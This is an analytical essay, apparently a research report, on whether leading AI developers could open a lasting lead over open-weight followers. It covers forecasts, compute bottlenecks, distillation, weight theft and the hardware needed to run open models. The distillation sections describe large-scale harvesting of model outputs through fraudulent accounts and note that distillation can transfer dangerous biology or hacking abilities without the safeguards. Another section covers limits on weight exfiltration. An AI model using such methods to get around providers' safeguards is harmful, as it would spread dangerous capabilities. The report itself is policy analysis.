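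Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have taken benchmark results much too literally. He compared projected time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and the companies' internal horizons were also growing more slowly than the projections. This is strong evidence against forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to tasks lasting years, but weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic, because a company can double its pace with assistants that fail at many long tasks.

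Another measure is pre-training loss, which developers had mostly kept private. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

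*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to agree on common safety limits.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

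That looks like the start of the growth model's steepening curve, but there is a plainer explanation. OpenAI had made almost no progress on this measure for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's model of around March 2026 in much the same way.

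gw does not claim to have proved this, but it explains why the line bends where it does, and a release of stored-up progress would not repeat itself. Measurement problems could also account for part of the bend. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens during the period, which may make the early scores hard to compare with later ones, and its set of test text was small.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Neither curve can show who or what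 found the improvements, but both suggest that pre-training, which had looked close to exhausted at OpenAI, is again giving the leaders gains that followers will have to match.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

The best-known argument against a runaway loop is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a company doubles its number of AI researchers but gets no more chips to test their ideas. Progress would still speed up if the extra researchers could plan better experiments or learn what they need from small ones, but if every promising idea needed a large training run, the extra ideas would go untested.

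Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. More labour can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not for long if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that, with σ below 1, software could grow explosively only if φ were above 1, so that ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

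The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that time. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest they could use it in place of people. The resulting estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

But models also grew enormously over the same decade, and researchers can learn little about the largest model of 2024 from an experiment at the scale of the largest model of 2016. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. These had become more expensive relative to salaries. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

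Data from the same companies and years thus support a runaway loop under one reasonable assumption and rule it out under another. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They warn that the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much over the decade.

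Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu answer that if software doubles what each chip can do, the company's best model also effectively doubles in size, so the company can still run only as many experiments at that scale as before. The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the final model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed for this reason.

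*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that companies need compute for more than experiments. They also need it to run their AI researchers and to train each new model, and too little for either could hold them back. If each turn of the loop needs a new model that takes months to train, the doublings cannot keep getting shorter unless the company also shortens training.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR saw internal data that Whitfill and Wu did not have. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and even if σ is below 1, the company could avoid a bottleneck for a year by buying chips fast enough.

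A shortage of chips would make a runaway lead less likely, but it would not help most open-weight developers. The company with the most chips could run the most experiments if experiments limit progress, or the most AI researchers if AI labour can replace experiments. Critics of the runaway loop often argue convincingly that self-improvement would not accelerate without limit, but their arguments still allow for the leader to keep a lasting advantage in proportion to its spending.

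### Followers automate research too

When the leader's researchers are mostly AI, a follower can use AI for its research too. Its own models are only months behind, and it can also pay for the leaders' hosted models, at least where their providers do not weaken them for this kind of work.

The table above already assumes that the follower is equally automated, so equal automation alone does not refute the case for a widening gap. Whether the gap keeps widening depends on whether the leaders keep accelerating. If automation doubles everyone's pace once, and followers get the benefit a few months late, the gap grows during those months and then stops growing. Only repeated doublings, each coming sooner than the last, produce the pattern in the table, and METR has so far found about one doubling.

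Comparing METR's estimate with the measured lag gives a rough test of whether followers have sped up at all. Suppose open-weight developers were three months behind at the start of October 2025, in line with Epoch AI's earlier average, and have kept to their old pace since then, while the leader has moved at 1.9 times its old pace. By December 2026 the followers would have made fourteen months of old-pace progress, putting them eleven months of such progress past where the leader stood in October 2025. The leader would have reached that point in less than six months, in late March 2026, so the lag would now be about eight months.

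Raschka measured 93 days. On that index, at least, open-weight models must have sped up nearly as much as the leader.

Other tests are less conclusive. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives a lag of about six months, which is close to what Barry found for hacking. Followers may therefore not have sped up at all on hacking. Since METR's 1.9 includes models that Anthropic had not released, some of the leader's extra speed would not show up in any comparison of public models.

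## How leaders' advances reach other developers

In December 2026 open-weight models were only about three months behind on Raschka's index, even though at least one leader had roughly doubled its pace. Their developers must have picked up some of the leaders' advances or made similar ones themselves. They can read papers, hire people from the leading companies, train on the outputs of hosted models or profit from theft. Most of this would get harder if the leaders stopped releasing their best models and left most of the research to in-house AI systems.

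### Papers and people

A paper can describe a complete method, which other developers can start testing the same day. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that Google and OpenAI developed many of the ideas behind today's language models, including the modern Transformer design, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with more compute, and reasoning models. Developers with less compute could copy what worked without having to search for it themselves.

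The leaders could stop publishing, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that they already withhold a lot. Followers would still have each other's papers, which may be enough to get fairly close. Amazon shut its laboratory for advanced AI in July 2026, then surprised observers in December with Ergo, which is about six months behind the leaders. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the fully open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Ergo's architecture "fairly standard" (*Podcast #21*, 2026). But architecture is only part of how a model is made, and Amazon's data may have mattered more.

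Researchers who change jobs bring their new employer knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as which promising ideas failed. The employer can benefit within weeks, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. But early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI's article suggests that the pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably help other American companies more than they help the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. If AI agents did most of the research, people who left would also know fewer of the details.

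### How a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation can pass on abilities that the leaders never explain. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient is allergic to", and the teacher gives "penicillin" 70%, "latex" 20% and "nuts" 10%. Training then adjusts the student's weights to lower this quantity:

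loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student gives the same three percentages as the teacher.

A hosted model usually returns only the finished text, so an outsider who sees "penicillin" can't tell that the teacher also considered "latex". The student has to learn from y, the one token that the teacher wrote:

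loss = −log q(y)

Each example carries less information, but a developer can collect more examples. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) describes this as training on synthetic, or model-generated, data. This kind of training is among the field's most useful everyday methods, and leading companies also use it to make small models from their own large ones.

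To distil a model, a developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a set has on the order of a million prompts, and that the answers are very hard to learn from without the teacher's intermediate reasoning. This gives providers a good reason to hide or summarise that reasoning.

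The student then needs long reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and another model's answers can't replace them. The teacher can still write tasks or grade the results, but Lambert thinks graders add little and the strongest models cost too much to use this way.

Some abilities copy better than others partly because the student model sees only the situations its teacher got into. It can learn the layout of an answer or the steps of a short calculation from transcripts. On an hours-long software job, however, it will eventually make a mistake the teacher didn't make, and the transcripts may not show how to recover. Practice teaches recovery better, but it requires well-designed tasks and simulated workplaces. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert argues that for coding agents these tasks and workplaces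 now matter more than the teacher's answers and are much easier to hide.

Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field in which its own model is weak. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A first set of good answers there could get a follower started. In mathematics, where many models are already strong, training on the outputs of one more adds little. Distillation can even make the model being trained worse, and developers of fully open models have often found that outputs from a smaller model work better as training data than outputs from the strongest one.

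Distillation can transfer a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards, as happened in experiments that Anthropic mentions in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In those experiments, distillation could help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and details of the requests, in some cases with corroboration from other firms, and had traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic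 released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Followers can therefore start collecting answers almost as soon as a model comes out, although training a student model on them takes longer.

By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
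| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had kept exchanges for training. It said Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

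Others made similar accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed the American models that each of the six Chinese firms had targeted since late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

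China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the first three companies accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quotes Tian Feng, who called the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

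American officials also made such claims about Kimi K3 in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who objected that there was no evidence, some of whom pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

The fact that distillation is common does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. Large-scale copying probably took place, since more than one American company and three government agencies describe the same conduct. However, outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. The number of exchanges in the records is also a poor guide to how much a model improved.

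In February Lambert judged that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion. But he doubted that distillation was crucial.

Lambert's February estimate used much smaller numbers than Anthropic later published. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although Alibaba allegedly used some of them for ordinary engineering work. Lambert still held his view after Kimi K3 came out. Claude Fable 5 had appeared only weeks earlier, too late to have contributed much to K3's training, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability.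 Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a leader's answers are an excellent way to start training a model to reason, but considers them "far from being the primary driver of progress" in China.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says the company's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. He evidently thought distillation would have sped up their work.

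If the leaders kept their best models internal, nobody else could distill them by training on their answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Followers could still train on answers from older hosted models and from each other's models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's essay *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model.

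Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access will be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects more lasting damage. He argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

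### Theft of weights and secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, without training anything, even if the leader has never released the model. If AI systems do the leader's research, the thief can use the stolen model for research too, though running it still takes chips. So the argument that followers will fall far behind assumes that leaders can keep their weights safe. But theft might not help people who run models locally, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself.

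In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers who look for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 protects against routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 protects against their top-priority operations. RAND expected protection against the most capable states to take years of further investment.

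In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for a new model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it at a megabyte a second would take about a month, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic did not expect its measures to stop a state that specifically targeted it. Companies keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders can't say with confidence what level of security the leaders have reached since then.

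The distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes involved its models' outputs, not stolen weights. People have taken secrets, though. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios notes. Limiting outgoing data does little to stop the theft of methods, because a description of a better training method can fit in an email. A stolen method can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because it can help the thief build newer models. Thieves could still take weights or methods if the leaders released nothing, and an unreleased model that can do research would be a more tempting target than any model on sale today.

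### Rediscovery and the stable lag

Developers can sometimes reproduce a rival's advance knowing only that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, with an account of the method. How independently DeepSeek developed R1 is disputed, because OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning from OpenAI's models. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface.

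Cloutier and colleagues find their cycle of advance and imitation in early scaling and in agents as well as in reasoning.

Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he attributes this to established benchmarks, which give followers a clear target, and to the followers' "abundant talent and sufficient computing power" to reach it. Training a model close to the best costs little compared with serving one to millions of users. Distillation also makes up for some of the followers' shortage of chips, since a developer that buys a hosted model's answers is in effect renting the provider's computers.

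Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks part of the explanation is that Chinese open-weight developers concentrate slightly more on benchmark scores, which help them attract users and investors. He thinks closed models with similar scores tend to be more reliable in use. He puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months, longer than most published measurements, and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the models have and lack.

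Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead where public data and benchmarks help little. Millions of people use Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools at work, and the companies can train on what succeeds and what fails. Fields such as law and medicine have long, specialised tasks and records that are not on the public web. He also expects open-weight developers to run into funding problems, perhaps from late 2026, with weaker models following three to nine months later. Measurements from December are too early to test that prediction.

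He describes progress at the leading companies as the accumulation of many small and medium-sized improvements, which are harder to rediscover than one large idea. A hundred improvements of 1% each multiply to a gain of about 2.7 times. A rival studying the finished model might guess that its maker had found a new kind of training, but it could hardly guess a hundred adjustments and would have to find most of them through its own experiments. AI agents are well suited to searching for many small improvements. Automating research could therefore make rediscovery harder even if the leaders kept selling their best models, and harder still if rivals never saw those models.

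### From months to years

For the lag to reach years, leaders would have to keep their best models and methods in-house for long periods and prevent their theft. Their gains would also have to come from experiments or data that others can't match. Followers would have to be much slower at automating their own research because they lacked chips, money or good enough models. Finally, no well-funded newcomer would have to be able to do what Amazon did with Ergo.

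Some of these conditions conflict. A leader that withholds its best model loses revenue and the user feedback that Lambert sees as its main advantage. It could release a weaker model and learn from its users, but followers could then distil that model. It is also unclear how soon AI will do most of the research. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not especially strong evidence that full automation was imminent.

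The lag also can't jump from months to years, because it grows by at most one day per day. Suppose open-weight models are seven months behind the leaders' internal ones, as estimated earlier from Cloutier and colleagues' figures. Even if followers made no progress, the lag would take another 17 months to reach two years. If instead the leader doubled its pace, and followers kept to the leader's old pace and learned nothing from the leader, the lag would take almost three and a half years to reach two years.

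The capability gap would widen much sooner than the lag. After one year on those assumptions, the lag would have grown only from 7 months to 9.5, but the gap would have grown from 7 to 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

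## What hardware strong models need

Publishing a model's weights helps only people who can run it. Two short calculations, one for memory and one for speed, show roughly whether a machine can do so. The best open-weight models of late 2026 need more memory and speed than personal computers have, but an organisation with several hundred thousand dollars to spend can run them.

### Memory and speed

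A computer needs room in its memory for all of a model's weights:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers have traditionally stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, but many models work nearly as well with the numbers rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits, or half a byte, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes. The files are slightly larger because some of the numbers keep more bits; Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists its files at 626 gigabytes in the 4-bit version and 2.22 terabytes in the 16-bit one. Both models also need memory for the text they are processing, and that amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

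A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch weights from memory. With a single user, fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets the maximum speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. To reduce the data read for each token, large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the network into "experts" and uses only a few of them per token. Ergo has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, plus one that is always active. About 55 billion of its parameters are active for each token, which means reading 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and has 104 billion active parameters, or 52 gigabytes per token. This design doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model, because the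 next token may need different experts and all of them have to be loaded.

Reports from hobbyists fit the formula fairly well. CraftRigs, a guide to home hardware, reports 7 to 10 tokens a second for Kimi K2.5, an older model with about a trillion parameters, on a computer with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The model's weights had to be rounded to 1.8 bits each to fit. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so the computer reads about 7.2 gigabytes per token. Ordinary desktop memory delivers about 90 gigabytes a second, which allows about 12 tokens a second. Such severe rounding also makes the model less accurate, so the original model's benchmark results don't quite apply to this version.

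### From a gaming card to a server

The table applies both calculations to three machines, using the 4-bit versions of the models. The speeds are upper limits for one user.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Ergo | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1.8 TB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Workstation with eight channels of ordinary memory | 768 GB | 0.4 TB | 15 tokens a second | Does not fit |
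| Server with eight Nvidia B300 cards | 2.3 TB | 64 TB | 2,300 tokens a second | 1,200 tokens a second |

The RTX 5090 has more memory than any other consumer card, according to TensorFeed. It could run Ergo at about 65 tokens a second if the model fitted in its memory, but holding the files would take 20 cards. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September 2026, about two and a half times Nvidia's list price. At that price, the cards alone would cost more than €100,000.

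A year earlier the same card had cost less than $2,500. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, attributes much of the increase to the rising cost of video memory, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen another 35% in three months. AI data centres compete for memory from the same few makers, so the building boom that gives leading developers more computing power also makes it more expensive to run a model at home. Workstations become more expensive too, because a model like Ergo mainly needs a machine with a lot of memory.

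The workstation in the table can run Ergo at 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read but much less suitable for an agent. Amazon reports that Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task on Amazon's own set of software tasks. Amazon's hosted version produces more than 400 tokens a second, about 27 times the workstation's speed. If Ergo spent all 14.3 minutes generating tokens at that rate, the same task would take the workstation over six hours.

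Adding machines solves the memory problem more easily than the speed problem. In the Hugging Face discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, one user recommends linking 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers as the cheapest way to run the model. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so together they can hold it. But if each computer holds a few of the model's layers, every token has to pass through all 16 in turn, and the group runs no faster than a single DGX Spark with enough memory would. With the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, the limit is about 5 tokens a second. Splitting each layer across the machines can be faster, but requires them to exchange results constantly over a network.

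A server avoids this because fast links connect its cards. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a setup guide for widely used software for running models, lists several kinds of server that can run the model, including ones with Nvidia's older H200 cards. Eight H200s have 1.13 terabytes of memory in total, so Kimi K3 needs two eight-card servers, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a user's successful attempt. Featherless estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3 costs about $740,000. The company may have reason to estimate high, since its customers are people who decide not to buy their own hardware, but nearly all individuals would be unable to afford even half that sum.

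For a bank, a large hospital or a government department, $740,000 is an ordinary equipment purchase, but whether it makes sense depends on how much they use the server. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size as Kimi K3, and Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for it, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A hospital whose staff generated 100 million output tokens a day would take about two years to spend $740,000 on the hosted version, ignoring the smaller charge for input. A server's owner also pays for electricity and staff to run it. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, likewise finds that self-hosting Ergo costs more than using Amazon's service, and that some businesses accept this to keep their data in house.

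Amazon tuned its open-weight model Ergo for its own chips, and it was unclear how easily other companies would get it running at first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

The premise that users cannot run strong models at a useful scale on their own hardware therefore holds for most individuals. It is false for many organisations if "useful" means serving their own staff, but it may still hold for work that needs thousands of agents at once.

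### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents took 88 hours, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that turning the proof into a form a computer could check took 17 more. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

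Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent on one machine about a century. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives the output as 130 billion tokens, or about 41 tokens a second for each agent. The workstation in the table, at 15 tokens a second, would need about 275 years. Many of the agents presumably spent their time on ideas that failed, and a patient mathematician with one good agent might have skipped some of those. But nobody knew in advance which ideas to skip, so it helped to try many at once.

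Work like this favours data centres even when the weights are public, partly because a server can handle many requests together. Once a chip has fetched some weights, it can use them for every request that needs them before it fetches more. Suppose a server running Ergo works on 1,000 requests at once. Together they will need almost all the experts, so the server may have to read the full 626 gigabytes, but that one read produces 1,000 tokens. That is about 0.6 gigabytes per token, compared with 27.5 for someone running one agent at home. Adding requests stops helping once the arithmetic, or the memory for each request's text, becomes the bottleneck.

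Data centres also keep their machines busy. OpenAI's agents together produced about 410,000 tokens a second. If one large server could produce 10,000 a second across all its users, matching the run would take 41 servers, which would cost about $30 million at Featherless's price. Few buyers would spend that for 88 hours of work, but a cloud company can use the same servers for other customers the following week.

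For the same reason, outsiders can rent hardware that it would make no sense for them to buy. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 130 billion output tokens would cost $1.3 million, which a government or a rich university could pay. They could also download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines. Vast.ai, which offers servers with eight B300 cards, says in *Kimi K3* that customers pay only for the computing they use. So hardware alone did not keep others from attempting the Navier–Stokes problem on this scale, but the model they would have needed was available only inside OpenAI.

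Renting works only while somebody has spare machines, though. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them (*The Epoch Brief*, 1 June). If that continues, companies that own both chips and models may prefer to keep the chips for their own work, particularly if automated research is the most valuable use for them. A state that won't let details of its networks leave its own buildings can't rent machines abroad even if some are available.

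### Smaller models

The best open-weight models keep getting bigger. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 had more than four times as many 19 months later. But small models are improving too. In its most recent measurement, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on a general index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was among the world's strongest models when it came out in December 2024.

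If the same were true in December 2026, the owner of a gaming card would be using a model about as good as the best closed models of late 2025 or early 2026, which would be plenty for the clinic's summaries. But there are reasons to expect a longer lag. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks than large ones. Its tests were mostly questions with short answers, while much of the progress since then has been in agents that work for hours. And a card that cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI did its calculation now costs at least twice as much.

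Even an enthusiast's forecast implies a longer lag. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a single RTX 5090 gaming card to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models on AISI's hacking tests, so the card would be about two years behind them. Phones seem to be about as far behind, at least on easy tests. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found that a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 that runs on a phone had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months. He tested them on short programming exercises, which are weak evidence about longer jobs.

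*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms, better chips and competition between sellers all contribute. A hosted service benefits from all three, but someone running models on a graphics card they already own benefits only from the better algorithms.

### Wider access and higher performance

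In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys better performance, so those who spend the most can reach levels no one has reached before.

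Their analysis concerns the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to running a model. If a new method halves the computation per token, a workstation that runs a model too slowly can run it faster, and a company running 10,000 agents can run 20,000 on the same chips.

Both effects can operate while the gap between developers stays the same. Suppose performance rises by one point whenever a developer's effective compute doubles, where effective compute is spending multiplied by efficiency. A leader that spends $1 billion will always be about 10 points ahead of a developer that spends $1 million, because a thousandfold difference is about ten doublings. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That would add 2.6 points a year to both developers, so the smaller one would reach the leader's starting point in a little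 under four years, by which time the leader would also have gained 10 points.

Leading developers also increase their spending. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the example, that growth would add two points to the lead every year unless the smaller developer's budget grew just as fast.

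By contrast, MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues that each extra dollar of computing buys less improvement than the last, so cheaply trained "meek" models will eventually come close to the best ones. Pilz and colleagues agree that this can happen where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little benefit. The clinic's short summaries may well be approaching such a ceiling.

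Long tasks probably leave much more room for improvement than short ones, because small differences in reliability add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so in about 90%. Two models that score almost equally on a test of single questions could therefore perform very differently as agents, unless they are good at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Pilz and colleagues add that in direct contests, such as trading or lawsuits, even a slight advantage can bring most of the reward. A state defending its networks is also in such a contest.

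The kind of improvement researchers find also matters. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes methods that help models of any size from methods that help mainly at large scale. In tests on small language models, the general methods together gave the same benefit as up to 3.5 times more compute. The scale-dependent methods made the smallest models worse, though this harm disappeared as the models grew. These models were tiny by current standards, so the tests can't show how much a leading developer would gain. Epoch AI gives a larger example, the Transformer design, which is worth 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale. Methods like that also help well-funded followers such as DeepSeek, which trained V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours even though export controls restricted which chips it could buy. Such methods do less for someone trying to get more out of a 30-billion-parameter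 model at home.

Automated research would probably strengthen the performance effect sooner. A company can use a discovery on the day its agents make it, while everyone else must wait for it to spread. If the discovery makes the agents cheaper to run, the company can also run more of them. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a 2023 footnote that such automated workers might further improve the leaders' efficiency.

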